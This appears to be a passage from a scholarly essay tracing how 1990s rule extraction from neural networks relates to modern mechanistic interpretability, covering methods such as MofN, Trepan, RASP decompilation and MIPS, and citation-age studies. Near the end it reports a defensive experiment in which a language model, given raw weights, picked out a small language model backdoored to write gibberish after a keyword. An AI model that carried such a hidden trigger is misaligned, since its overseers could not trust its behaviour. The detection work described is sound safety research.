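### Would rule extraction count as mechanistic?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the kind of explanation it produces. An explanation has to meet four conditions:

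- **Model-level**: it explains the network itself, not a larger system that adds tools or further models.
- **Ontic**: it refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions that help people predict it.
- **Causal-mechanistic**: it traces the steps from input to output without gaps. A correlation, a purpose or a general law is not enough.
- **Falsifiable**: evidence could show it to be wrong.

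They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which rule extraction researchers call fidelity, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the explanation's intermediate values to closely match the network's activations at each layer.

Trepan, MofN and interval analysis produce model-level explanations, since they deal with a network in isolation. Their claims are also falsifiable, because a single input on which the rules and the network disagree refutes a claim of perfect agreement. The three methods differ on the other two conditions.

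Trepan meets neither requirement. The tests in its trees don't correspond to anything inside the network. Trepan selects them because they separate the network's answers well, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this kind of statistical relevance with mechanism.

MofN meets both, at least in the type of explanation it gives. Its rules describe actual units, are derived from their weights, and form a chain from the inputs through the hidden units to the output. The chain's faithfulness to the network varies, since MofN averages weights and deletes links. Its promoter rules reproduced only a tenth of the network's errors, so on the other errors the chain must differ from the network's computation somewhere.

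The names given to the hidden units are less well supported than the rules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it meets three conditions: the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and copying the pattern into the processing of another input should make the network more likely to treat that input as having the property. MofN's zeroing test addresses only the second condition.

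Interval analysis is harder to classify. Thrun's proofs pass through every layer and put correct bounds on the network's activations. The finished rule leaves out these bounds and only links a region of inputs to a class, so on its own it is no more mechanistic than a branch of a Trepan tree. Publishing the intervals with the rule would help only partly, because they can be much wider than the activations' actual range, and because they prove that the network must give a certain answer without identifying the algorithm that produces it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that interpretability researchers are not primarily interested in proving theorems about networks.

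DeepRED's intermediate rules come closer to qualifying, since they describe each layer in terms of the one below. But merging removes the hidden units from the final rules. For the XOR network, this leaves 128 rules with eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in all. The layer sizes suggest that the network computes seven two-input XORs arranged in a tree. Writing each XOR as two rules with two conditions each would take 28 conditions in all and would also show how the network works.

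DeepRED's trees have another weakness as causal explanations, because C4.5 learns them from recorded activations, not from the weights. Suppose two units always switch on together in the training data, but only one affects the unit above. The tree may pick the wrong one. Ablating each unit would reveal the mistake, but DeepRED does not include this test.

The fourth premise is therefore true of pedagogical methods but not of MofN. General surveys made it look more accurate than it was. Ras and colleagues define rule extraction by its use of a network's inputs and outputs, although they also describe decompositional methods. Dao and Lee class it as an approach that needs no access to a network's internals. A newcomer who relied on either description would have concluded that rule extraction never examined those internals.

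### Different aims

Supporters of this view can accept that MofN is mechanistic and still argue that most of the older research had another purpose. Zhou thought its main goal was an accurate, readable classifier, so people should use another technique if it was more accurate than a neural network on some problem. Safety researchers cannot replace the network, because it is what they need to understand.

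In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) draw a related distinction between global and holistic explanations. A global explanation gives some information about a whole model, such as the average effect of one input on the output. A holistic explanation would cover the model's entire functional organisation, which they take to be the goal of mechanistic interpretability. A Trepan tree is global in this sense but not holistic.

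Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers could make it classify an apple as a phone by sticking a label reading "phone" on the apple. A method that highlighted the label as important would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers studying the model's internals found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

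The two fields' aims differed, but not completely. Zhou complained that some rule extraction researchers cared only about fidelity, so those researchers, at least, were not just looking for a better classifier. Early work on circuits also fell well short of a holistic explanation, and Casper's complaint about toy problems applies to that work as much as to rule extraction's XOR networks.

The CLIP research shows one practical advantage over the older methods. Researchers could learn something useful by explaining only a few neurons in a large model. DeepRED and NN2Rules had to connect inputs to outputs through the whole network, so the network had to be small.

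### Failures worth knowing about

The limits of the older methods are a good reason not to run MofN or DeepRED on a language model. They can also explain why NLP researchers, who were not cut off in the same way, did not adopt rules and decision trees. They are a weaker reason not to read the papers, because some of the failures are directly relevant to the goals of mechanistic interpretability.

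Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks learn, an assumption they call the principle of explanatory optimism. Thrun doubted a very similar assumption in 1994, with 10,000 rules for a robot arm as evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. Kolen objected in 1993 that researchers who extracted automata built their own assumptions into the result. Neither Thrun's warning nor Kolen's depends on small networks or named inputs, so the four premises cannot explain why the newer field made so little use of them.

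Little evidence also suggests that anyone considered the older methods and rejected them. The founders' published recollections do not mention rule extraction. Its technical limits may justify the neglect in hindsight, but they could not have deterred people who had never read about it.

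## The view that rule extraction had lost its influence before 2020

By 1999, leading rule extraction researchers were already writing that their field had not had the impact it should. On this view, machine learning as a whole had stopped paying attention to rule extraction before mechanistic interpretability began, so anyone who took up interpretability in 2020, from AI safety or elsewhere, joined a field that no longer passed on the older work. This could explain why founders such as Olah did not start from the older methods, which separate forums and training programmes cannot explain.

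### Three assessments from inside the field

In *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* (1999), Craven and Shavlik wrote that the field had had limited impact, though they thought the need for readable descriptions of complex models was greater than ever. They blamed issues that researchers commonly overlooked, which Johansson, König and Niklasson identified in *The Truth is in There* (2004) as scalability and generality. Most researchers had tested their methods only for accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility.

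Craven and Shavlik used "scalability" to mean how a method's running time and the readability of its results change as networks and data sets grow. They recommended methods that let users give up some fidelity for simpler rules, and "anytime" methods, which return the best answer found so far whenever the user stops them. They used "generality" to mean that a method should work on any network, whatever its architecture or training, and ideally on models other than neural networks. Trepan came close to this standard, but MofN, which Shavlik had also helped design, did not.

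This was sensible advice for reaching more users, but it led away from studying mechanisms, because a method that works on every kind of model cannot depend on the internals of any particular kind.

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, who had proposed the 1995 taxonomy, reviewed the field again in 2000 with two colleagues. They found that most of the work had focused on feedforward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output. One question they left open was how to predict which problems rule extraction would handle better than an ordinary decision tree. After ten years, researchers still could not tell potential users when the methods were worth using. *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction* later addressed a similar question by trying to predict the benefit from the properties of a data set.

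Ten years later, *Quo vadis?* (Diederich, Tickle and Geva, 2010) reported some significant applications of rule extraction, but data-mining tools generally did not include it, and a commercial breakthrough still seemed some way off. The paper identified the lack of proper evaluation techniques in experiments and of larger benchmark data sets as obstacles. Johansson's thesis on rule extraction for data mining had found that no existing algorithm met all five criteria of accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility, scalability and generality.

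These assessments come from a small circle of people, some of whom were also promoting a new method. Craven and Shavlik went on to describe their own work on the neglected issues, and Johansson's thesis introduced a new algorithm. Still, they agree that the field had fallen short, and anyone could check whether data-mining software included rule extraction. But they judged success mainly by practical use, which is little evidence of how much the methods could help someone understand networks.

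### Credit scoring, advertising and support vector machines

El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted 81 distinct methods in the 89 papers they reviewed. They suggest that the decline after the 1990s may have followed a general loss of interest in neural networks. Researchers who stayed with rule extraction mostly looked for users in business and medicine, or moved to other models.

*Using rule extraction to improve the comprehensibility of predictive models* argued for rule extraction in fields that required explanations, such as medical diagnosis and credit scoring. Neural networks had beaten older techniques in benchmark studies, but the need for explanations had largely confined them to research. The reference list of *Quo Vadis?* includes a 2003 paper on credit risk by Baesens and colleagues, which appeared in *Management Science*, where few people studying neural networks would have looked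 for it.

In a study of advertising, Johansson and colleagues trained networks to predict, four weeks ahead, whether a car brand would have a "good week", when an unusually high share of people surveyed remembered the brand. They had 100 weeks of training data and 50 weeks of test data for each of four brands. Their method, G-REX, evolved candidate rules by genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. It scored each rule by how closely it matched the networks' predictions, with a penalty for length. One rule predicted a good week for Ford if television spending was "rather high" and the previous effect "very high".

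On one measure, the share of people who named the brand first, G-REX's rules were right in 85% of test weeks on average. The networks were right in 82%, and decision trees learned directly from the data were right in 62%. For Hyundai, the rules were right in 94% of weeks and the networks in 74%, so the two disagreed in at least a fifth of weeks. The rules were more useful for prediction, but they described the networks poorly because they differed from them so often.

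Other researchers turned to support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) described SVMs as the state of the art in classification. SVMs are as hard to interpret as neural networks, so researchers wanted to extract rules from them too. Martens, Huysmans and colleagues applied SVM rule extraction to credit scoring in a 2008 book chapter. But SVMs don't have layers of learned hidden units, so this research could add little to what researchers knew about those units.

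In the introduction to the same book, *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, Diederich (2008) called the results of most studies "not very meaningful" because they came from SVMs trained on benchmarks with only a few inputs. SVMs were designed for data with very many inputs, such as text and images.

Diederich's own case study used 914 business news articles from the Persian Gulf. The SVMs learned to identify an article's author, topic or emotional tone from how often each word appeared. Diederich then trained decision trees to imitate the SVMs, using only the first 200 words of the vocabulary because the tree learner could not handle all of it. For one author, this produced seven short rules, one of which attributed an article to that author if "number" was frequent enough and "market" rare enough. Such a rule is easy to read, but words taken out of context explain little about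 a writer's style.

The rules for emotional tone were worse. Only 8 of the 120 articles used to extract them belonged to the target class, and in cross-validation the tree misclassified nearly all of these. Its overall error was 13.3%, compared with 6.7% for always answering "no".

### The neurosymbolic branch

Neurosymbolic AI stayed closer to the original project. Its researchers had their own workshop series from 2005. They treated extraction as one half of a cycle in which they put logical knowledge into a network, trained the network and extracted the improved knowledge, much as KBANN and MofN had done.

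D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay's 2001 method shows what logic added. They proved that their extraction was sound, meaning that every extracted rule is true of the network. To reduce the search, they ordered the possible inputs so that testing one could settle the result for many others. For example, if every weight in a network is positive, switching on another input can never switch the output off. Once a test shows that inputs A and B are enough to activate the output, the method does not have to test A, B and C. The paper appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the best-known journals in the field.

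In November 2019, four months before the Circuits thread began, Odense's *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks* reported that researchers had seldom used rule extraction to explain deep networks. Odense's main explanation was that a full account of a deep network needs rules for each layer that feed into rules for the next, so errors in early layers can build up in later ones. If the rules for each of five layers were right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoiled the final answer, the whole chain would be right only about 77% of the time. Deep networks also have many hidden units to describe.

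Odense extracted M-of-N rules from several deep networks and found that, in general, only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate. For a face-recognition network, Odense wrote a rule for one person in terms of the hidden units just below the output, then used saliency methods to show which parts of a photograph activated each of those units. Odense was trying to find meanings for hidden units that nobody had named in advance, a problem the Circuits researchers also worked on.

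Extraction later fell behind other approaches even within this branch. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning, published between January 2017 and June 2025. Of these, 79 extracted symbols from trained networks, 71 added symbolic knowledge during training, and 123 built hybrid systems. After 2020, work on adding symbolic knowledge and building hybrid systems grew faster, while extraction levelled off.

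### What deep learning changed

In 2012, a deep network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin, after training on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The promoter problem had 106 examples, and the MONK's problems had 432. Machine learning researchers were no longer much persuaded by results on datasets that small. The larger benchmarks that Diederich and colleagues had asked for in 2010 soon existed, but they consisted of pixels and raw text, which were poorly suited to rule extraction.

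The new benchmarks also weakened the main argument for rule extraction. In the 1990s, researchers could show that extracted rules were nearly as accurate as a network and suggest using the rules instead. For photographs, nobody had a short list of rules that came close, so people had to keep the network and explain it another way.

Meanwhile, the meaning of "interpretability" shifted from describing whole networks towards explaining single decisions. Of the 81 rule extraction methods El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted, 78 are global and describe a network's behaviour on all inputs. Only three are local, explaining one decision at a time. Many of the methods that became popular for deep networks, such as saliency maps, are local, so they don't require a compact description of the whole network. LORE, one of the three local rule methods, generates variations on a single input, records the network's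 answers and fits a small decision tree to them.

Stan and colleagues date the revival of interest in explanation to the mid-2010s. They link it to the European Union's adoption of its data protection law in 2016, the US defence agency DARPA's launch of a research programme the same year, and a first workshop on explainable AI at a major conference in 2017. They say machine learning researchers had largely set explanation aside in the 1990s and 2000s. That may be true of the field in general, but the 1990s were also the most productive decade for rule extraction. A newcomer who learned this version of the history would have had no reason to look for earlier methods.

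Even highlighting important inputs was not entirely new. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe a "causal index" from the 1990s, which multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and adds the products. If one path has weights of 2 and 3 and another has weights of 1 and −4, the index is 6 − 4 = 2, so the input tends to raise the output.

### How far back papers cite

If machine learning researchers generally neglect old work, the gap needs no explanation specific to AI safety. Several groups have measured the age of the papers that researchers cite.

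Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, collected about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields, posted between 2013 and 2022. They calculated the mean age in years of the works each paper cited, then averaged over all papers in a field:

| Field | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.61 | 7.24 |
| Machine learning | 10.91 | 7.61 |
| NLP | 10.90 | 6.15 |
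| Computer vision | 9.54 | 5.93 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 12.95 | 14.23 |
| Partial differential equations | 14.93 | 17.17 |

The figure for machine learning in 2020 was 7.68 years, which corresponds to work from about 2012. Towell and Shavlik's paper on MofN was 27 years old when the Circuits thread began that year.

*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) studied about 71,500 NLP papers. The share of citations to work at least ten years old peaked at about 30% in 2014 and had fallen to about 17.5% by 2021. But reference lists grew by 42% over those years. At those rates, a 2014 paper with 20 references would have had about six old ones, and a 2021 paper with 28 would have had about five. Most of the fall in the share therefore came from adding new references rather than dropping old ones.

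The studies disagree about the cause. Nguyen and Eger believe that fast-moving fields naturally cite recent work because new results quickly make old ones outdated. The number of machine learning preprints in their data also grew about twentyfold in nine years, so there was far more recent work to cite. In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) sampled papers published between 1980 and 2023 in NLP, machine learning and 20 other fields. They found that citation of work more than ten years old had fallen from its peak by 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning, compared with an average of 2.2% across the other 20 fields. Adjusting for the number of papers reduced the decline in NLP only slightly, to 10.4%. But the adjustment is crude, because it divides citation age by the logarithm of a field's yearly output and does not compare the citations with the numbers of old and new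 papers available to cite.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares research on evaluation metrics, which score the quality of generated text, with research on reward models, which do the closely related task of scoring a language model's answers during training. In 2025, the work cited was on average 5.0 years old in papers on evaluation metrics and 3.6 years old in papers on reward models. This suggests that a newer field can overlook its neighbour's older results even without separate institutions like those that grew up around AI safety, although newer fields also have less old work of their own to cite.

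These figures are all averages. They make it unsurprising that a 2020 paper would leave out one from 1993, but they cannot show whether the older paper was relevant.

### Old papers that came back

*On Forgetting to Cite Older Papers* (Bollmann and Elliott, 2020) provides the best evidence against blaming age alone. The paper analyzes about 265,000 citations from 8,722 NLP papers published between 2010 and 2019. The mean age of cited work fell from 7.69 years in 2013 to 5.53 in 2019, but the number of citations per paper to work at least 15 years old hardly changed, although those citations went to a shrinking variety of papers.

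Three of the ten older papers cited most often in 2019 did not appear in any reference list in the data before 2014. One was a 1992 paper on reinforcement learning. The other two, both from 1997, introduced the LSTM and the bidirectional recurrent network. All three are about as old as MofN and Trepan. NLP researchers went back to them once deep learning made them useful, even though most of their citations went to recent work. Age and fashion therefore cannot fully explain why rule extraction stayed forgotten. The view must also explain why rule extraction lost its influence. The most obvious reason is that its methods worked poorly on large networks, so the view partly depends on the claim that the older methods had little to offer later researchers.

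Even if rule extraction was weak as a field, it could still contain results worth using. In 2008 Diederich described it as a way of partially or completely "decompiling" a network, and called this about halfway to verifying the network as software. Diederich wanted such transparency for air traffic control and power plants, but admitted that existing algorithms could not prove that a network met a specification. Still, the aim was already in print when Elhage and colleagues used the same comparison with compiled programs to explain mechanistic interpretability in 2021.

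The literature was also not hard to find for someone who knew the term "rule extraction". El Mekkaoui and colleagues list seven earlier surveys of rule extraction from feedforward networks, and Jacobsson reviewed the work on recurrent networks in 2005. New research continued, including *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024). The 79 extraction studies that Stan and colleagues found amount to about nine a year. But in 2022, researchers posted more than 37,000 preprints in the four AI fields that Nguyen and Eger examined. A newcomer was unlikely to come across rule extraction by chance, and someone searching for "interpretability" or "reverse engineering" might not have thought to try "rule extraction".

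Weiss and colleagues based their 2017 method partly on Omlin and Giles's 1996 method, so people who did find the older work could use it.

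## The view that the ideas arrived by other routes

After working on recurrent networks, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published RASP in 2021, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Interpretability researchers have since built several tools on it. On this view, such links show that people overstate the separation between the two fields. Ideas from rule extraction, or ideas very close to them, reached the study of modern networks through automata theory, program synthesis, distillation and causal abstraction, but few people noticed because the vocabulary had changed.

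Later work descends from earlier work if someone can trace a link between them, such as shared authors, a reused method or an acknowledged influence. Similar results alone do not establish descent. If two groups arrived at the same method separately, their work converged, which suggests the older idea was sound but not that it had any influence. In other cases the work only looks similar, because both groups produce rules or programs but by unrelated methods.

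### From automata to programs for transformers

Finite-state automata suit recurrent networks, but attention heads can use every earlier position at once. Friedman and colleagues point out that this allows patterns automata cannot capture. RASP describes such patterns with a "select" operation, which compares positions in a text, and an "aggregate" operation, which combines information from the selected positions. Other operations change the value at each position separately.

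In 2023 Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. This gave researchers networks with known mechanisms on which to test interpretability methods. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, went the other way and recovered programs from transformers trained in the normal way. Their method has three steps:

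1. Rewrite the transformer as a program in a dialect of RASP, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the network. The translation is exact if one component, layer normalisation, behaves as a linear function.
2. Replace parts of the program with constants, as long as its predictions still match the network's.
3. Replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ready-made operations, such as "select the matching symbol", wherever the match survives.

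Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. This is a strict form of fidelity, because to match on an input, the two must agree at every position the network was trained on.

Most of the effort goes into pruning, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. When the task was to find the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer transformer became a 56-line program and a four-layer transformer became a 16,201,616-line program. Pruning reduced both to the same three lines, which score each character by its share of the string. For "abaca", "a" scores 0.6 and "b" and "c" score 0.2 each, so the program answers "a".

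The networks were small, with at most four layers and four attention heads per layer. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Networks handled the longer inputs on 22 tasks, and extraction succeeded on 17 of these: all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of the 14 formal languages. It failed on all six tasks where no network handled the longer inputs. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple RASP program, although parts of a model might.

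The best evidence for the view is a line of work that descends from Omlin and Giles's 1996 method. That method led to Weiss and colleagues' work on automata. The same researchers later wrote RASP, and Huang and colleagues extract programs in a dialect of it. However, later researchers inherited the search for a formal machine that fits the architecture, not a way of extracting one. Huang and colleagues instead took their pruning technique from research on circuits. The line also begins with recurrent networks and doesn't include MofN or Trepan.

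### How MIPS turns a network into Python

Program synthesis provided another route. About a year after Casper compared mechanistic interpretability to program synthesis, *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS, or "mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis". MIPS trains a recurrent network on examples of a task, then automatically turns the network into a Python program.

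During training, MIPS looks for the smallest network that does the task perfectly. It varies the size of the hidden state and the width and depth of the two small networks that update the state and produce the output. There are more than 75 million combinations, so MIPS tries larger and larger networks until one succeeds, then searches back for the smallest. A hidden state of one number was enough for 16 of the tasks, and the largest had 81.

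Many different sets of weights give a network the same behaviour. For example, one can mix the numbers in the hidden state and adjust the later weights to undo the mixing. MIPS uses this freedom to simplify the weights, converting them to an equivalent form with more zeros. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer.

To extract a finite-state machine, MIPS groups the hidden states into clusters. If the clusters lie on a regular grid, an "integer autoencoder" replaces each position with whole numbers. In Michaud and colleagues' example, the states are at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each state equals 1.5k + 0.2, with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS then describes each state by its value of k alone.

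If the number of clusters is a power of two, the state may instead encode bits. MIPS then tries every way of labelling the clusters with bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The number of possible labellings grows from 24 for four clusters to about 21 trillion for 16.

The network is now a lookup table that gives the next state and output for each state and input. MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table and inserts them into a Python loop.

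For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which represented an output bit and a carry bit. With c and d as the next digits of the two numbers, the program computes

output = carry XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise

This is the method taught in schools. To add 3 and 1, written with the lowest digit first as 110 and 100, the program outputs 0 and carries 1, outputs 0 and carries 1 again, then outputs 1, giving 001, which is 4.

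MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, each time producing a program that was always right on the test data. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 with three attempts at each task. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. These results date from January 2024, and language models have improved enormously since. The comparison was rough even then, because it left out tasks that the recurrent networks used by MIPS could not learn, and because GPT-4 Turbo failed to sum the last two numbers in a list but succeeded with the last four. Michaud and colleagues claimed only that the two approaches complemented each other.

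### MIPS beside the automata of the 1990s

The middle of this process closely follows the method that Omlin and Giles published in 1996:

| Stage | Omlin and Giles | MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Train a recurrent network | To accept or reject strings | To turn one or two lists into another, with the smallest network that works |
| Simplify the weights | No such step | Convert them to a tidier equivalent form and round them |
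| Divide up the hidden states | Equal intervals, with the number set in advance | Clusters, with a search for a grid or a set of bits |
| Record the transitions | From region to region for each symbol | In a lookup table |
| Present the result | A finite-state automaton | Formulas in a Python program |

Clustering was not new either, since other researchers had already used it to extract automata. The main advance is in the last stage. If a network keeps a running total, an automaton needs a separate state for every total that can occur, and its diagram doesn't show that the states have anything to do with addition. MIPS writes "new total = old total + input", which also covers totals that never came up in training. A formula is also easier to verify. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that their adder works for all binary numbers, although the proof applies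 to the program and not to the network it came from.

MIPS also shares the older work's main assumption, that the network is really a finite-state machine. MIPS failed on tasks such as finding the most common digit in a list because the networks stored information in continuous variables. Kolen had warned about this mismatch in 1993.

Safety researchers apparently reached automata extraction without drawing on the older papers. Michaud and colleagues trace program synthesis back to Alonzo Church in 1957 and their methods of analysing networks to the Circuits thread, but do not mention the 1990s work on automata. In *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2024), a master's thesis that includes MIPS, Liao places the research in the "Tegmark AI Safety Group" at MIT and gives the danger of unsafe artificial general intelligence as a motive.

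*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a successor to MIPS, presents a transformer designed to be easy to convert into a program. It stores intermediate results as separate numbers instead of mixing them in one vector. During training, each attention head learns to copy a value from a single position, and small sub-networks do arithmetic on two values at a time.

The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 integer tasks, mostly taken from the MIPS benchmark, compared with 21 for MIPS. They were right only 2% of the time on a task about motion in a magnetic field, which MIPS also failed. But the method could handle five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS cannot handle.

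Zhang and colleagues also showed that a task does not determine which algorithm a network learns. Their network normally found the larger of two numbers by arithmetic, but when they removed the arithmetic units, it learned to pick out the larger number with attention instead. Their method clearly descends from both MIPS and RASP. Like MofN, it works only on networks built for the purpose.

### Testing a program by swapping activations

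In MIPS, programs are evaluated only by their answers. The theory of causal abstraction provides a stricter test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

Geiger and colleagues observe that people already know every low-level fact about a network, because they can read all its weights and activations. They lack a simpler algorithm that is faithful to those facts. The theory treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one. A researcher proposes which part of the network corresponds to each variable in the algorithm, and how to translate between their values.

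The researcher then tests the proposal with interchange interventions. As in activation patching, they copy part of the network's state from a run on a "source" input into a run on a "base" input. But they also copy the matching variable in the algorithm, then check whether the network and the algorithm produce the same output.

The function from Craven's small network can illustrate this. Its output is 1 when x₁ is true and at least two of "x₂", "x₃" and "not x₅" hold. Suppose the proposed algorithm first works out C, which is true if at least two of those three conditions hold, and then outputs 1 if both x₁ and C are true. Consider two networks that compute the function correctly:

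- Network A has one hidden unit for C and another that passes on x₁.
- Network B has a hidden unit for each of Craven's three longer rules, and outputs 1 if any of them is on.

The test uses these two inputs (x₄ makes no difference):

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₅ | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | true | false | false | true | false | 0 |
| Source | false | true | true | false | true | 0 |

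Copying C from the source into the base gives the algorithm a true x₁ and a true C, so it outputs 1. Network A also outputs 1 when its C unit takes the value from the source run. In network B, all three hidden units are off in both runs, because x₁ is false in the source and every rule requires it, while the base input fails the rules' other conditions. Copying any or all of these units therefore leaves the output at 0. The algorithm describes how network A works but not network B.

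The algorithm has perfect fidelity to both networks, so only the interventions reveal this difference. The 32 possible inputs form 1,024 pairs of base and source. Network A agrees with the algorithm on every pair. Network B agrees on only 768 pairs (75%) if the researcher treats its three hidden units together as the counterpart of C. Geiger and colleagues use this share to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network. In the theory, fidelity is the special case in which the algorithm has only two variables, the input and the output.

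*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that any program can be written as a causal model. In principle, researchers could therefore test MofN's rules or a program from MIPS in this way. The theory also lets a variable be spread over overlapping sets of units, so it can handle the distributed representations that led Thrun to give up on rules about hidden units. But someone still has to propose the algorithm to be tested, and for large language models, researchers can generally hope only for an approximate match.

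Causal abstraction overlaps with rule extraction, but it grew out of the philosophy and mathematics of causation. Scientists had already used it to simplify models of the weather and the brain. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) credits Geiger and colleagues with first applying it to the interpretation of AI models, although their own work cites a 2015 application to deep learning by Chalupka and colleagues. MofN's zeroing test was also meant to check a claim about one unit by intervening on it, but nothing suggests that causal abstraction came from that test.

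### Rules for an image network and for GPT-2

Some recent work does openly continue rule extraction. In *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) present their method, NeuroLogic, as a modern approach to a problem that Fu, as well as Towell and Shavlik, worked on in the 1990s.

NeuroLogic first identifies neurons that behave consistently for a given class, for example by being active on at least 95% of its inputs. It then finds the neurons in the layer below that contribute most to them, measured by weight times activation. For each of these it learns a threshold, which turns the activation into a true-or-false condition, and it learns rules that link the conditions to the class.

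The last step gives the conditions a meaning. For an image network, the method searches for regions of a picture whose removal makes a condition false, and a person names what these regions have in common. One rule for ResNet, a deep image network, identifies a dog by its nose, legs and ears.

This is much easier to understand than a rule about pixels. But for ResNet, NeuroLogic works at the output layer and relies on people to name the conditions. Odense had done something similar for a face-recognition network in 2019. The rule leaves out how the network detects a nose, which takes up most of its layers. NeuroLogic clearly continues the older field of rule extraction, so it is weak evidence that the field influenced the mechanistic interpretability community.

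Friedman and colleagues combined the two traditions more closely. They name rule extraction as a predecessor, but their rules describe features from sparse autoencoders, and much of their analysis builds on Elhage and colleagues' work on transformer circuits. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and sampled 100 features per head. The rules take three forms:

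- A **skip-gram rule** activates a feature when one word follows another at any distance, such as "then" after "If".
- An **absence rule** suppresses a feature. One feature responds to the end of web addresses, but not if "twitter" appears in the text.
- A **counting rule** depends on how often a word occurs. One feature responds more strongly when "games" appears several times.

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, but those texts would not reveal an absence rule. Friedman and colleagues confirmed these rules by adding one to four copies of a suppressing word to the start of a text, which lowered the feature's average activation.

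Skip-gram rules worked best in the early layers. Later layers needed more rules, and the match was still worse. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared the 100 texts that activated each feature most with 100 that did not activate it at all. It left out weakly activating texts, which should be the hardest to predict. This work shares its aim with the older rule extraction research it descends from, but takes most of its technique from mechanistic interpretability.

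### Distillation and small clinical tables

Distillation trains a simpler model to imitate the outputs of a more complex one, as Trepan did in 1996. The idea is still popular. In Stan and colleagues' review of symbolic explanation, rule sets and decision trees remain the most common forms of explanation. But distillation was of little use to people who wanted to know how a network works.

*From MLPs to Logic*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, shows how little this branch can change. They trained a network on 569 breast cancer cases with 30 measurements each, fitted a decision tree to imitate it, and turned the tree into 14 rules. The network was right 94% of the time and the full set of rules 89%. When they cut the rules to four, their accuracy rose to 92%. On a diabetes data set, they cut 31 rules to eight, which were right 73% of the time, compared with 77% for the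 network.

Removing rules improved the results because some were wrong or conflicted with others. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but report only accuracy for the final rules. Their work comes directly from the pedagogical methods of the 1990s and still uses datasets of a similar size. When it appeared, Huang and colleagues had already extracted programs from transformers.

### Language models that read weights

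The newest approach uses a general-purpose language model to translate a network's weights into code. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated and extended experiments by MIT researchers. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, then asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the weights into Python. The models had the rules of the game and could analyse the weights with code, but were instructed not to run the network.

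Both models succeeded within about six minutes. Each program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. The models also described the same mechanism, in which two hidden units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

This network was unusually easy to read. Only 815 of its weights were nonzero, and its decision units were always either fully on or fully off, as MofN and SUBSET require. A network trained to play Breakout uses nearly all its weights, most of them small.

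With trained networks, Astra mostly recovered information from the input layer. Given a network trained to play Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game. But it described the player as hitting a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to stand still and choose the "do nothing" action.

Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters each, one of which had a backdoor that made it write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra never identified the keyword, but it picked the backdoored model in all ten runs when the harmful examples had been mixed in throughout training, and in seven of ten when they came at the end.

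Astra's approach only resembles the older decompositional methods. In the original MIT experiments, Astra analysed small language models with a technique from Elhage and colleagues that nobody had mentioned to it. The only influence anyone has traced is therefore from mechanistic interpretability.

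## What reference lists show about who cited whom

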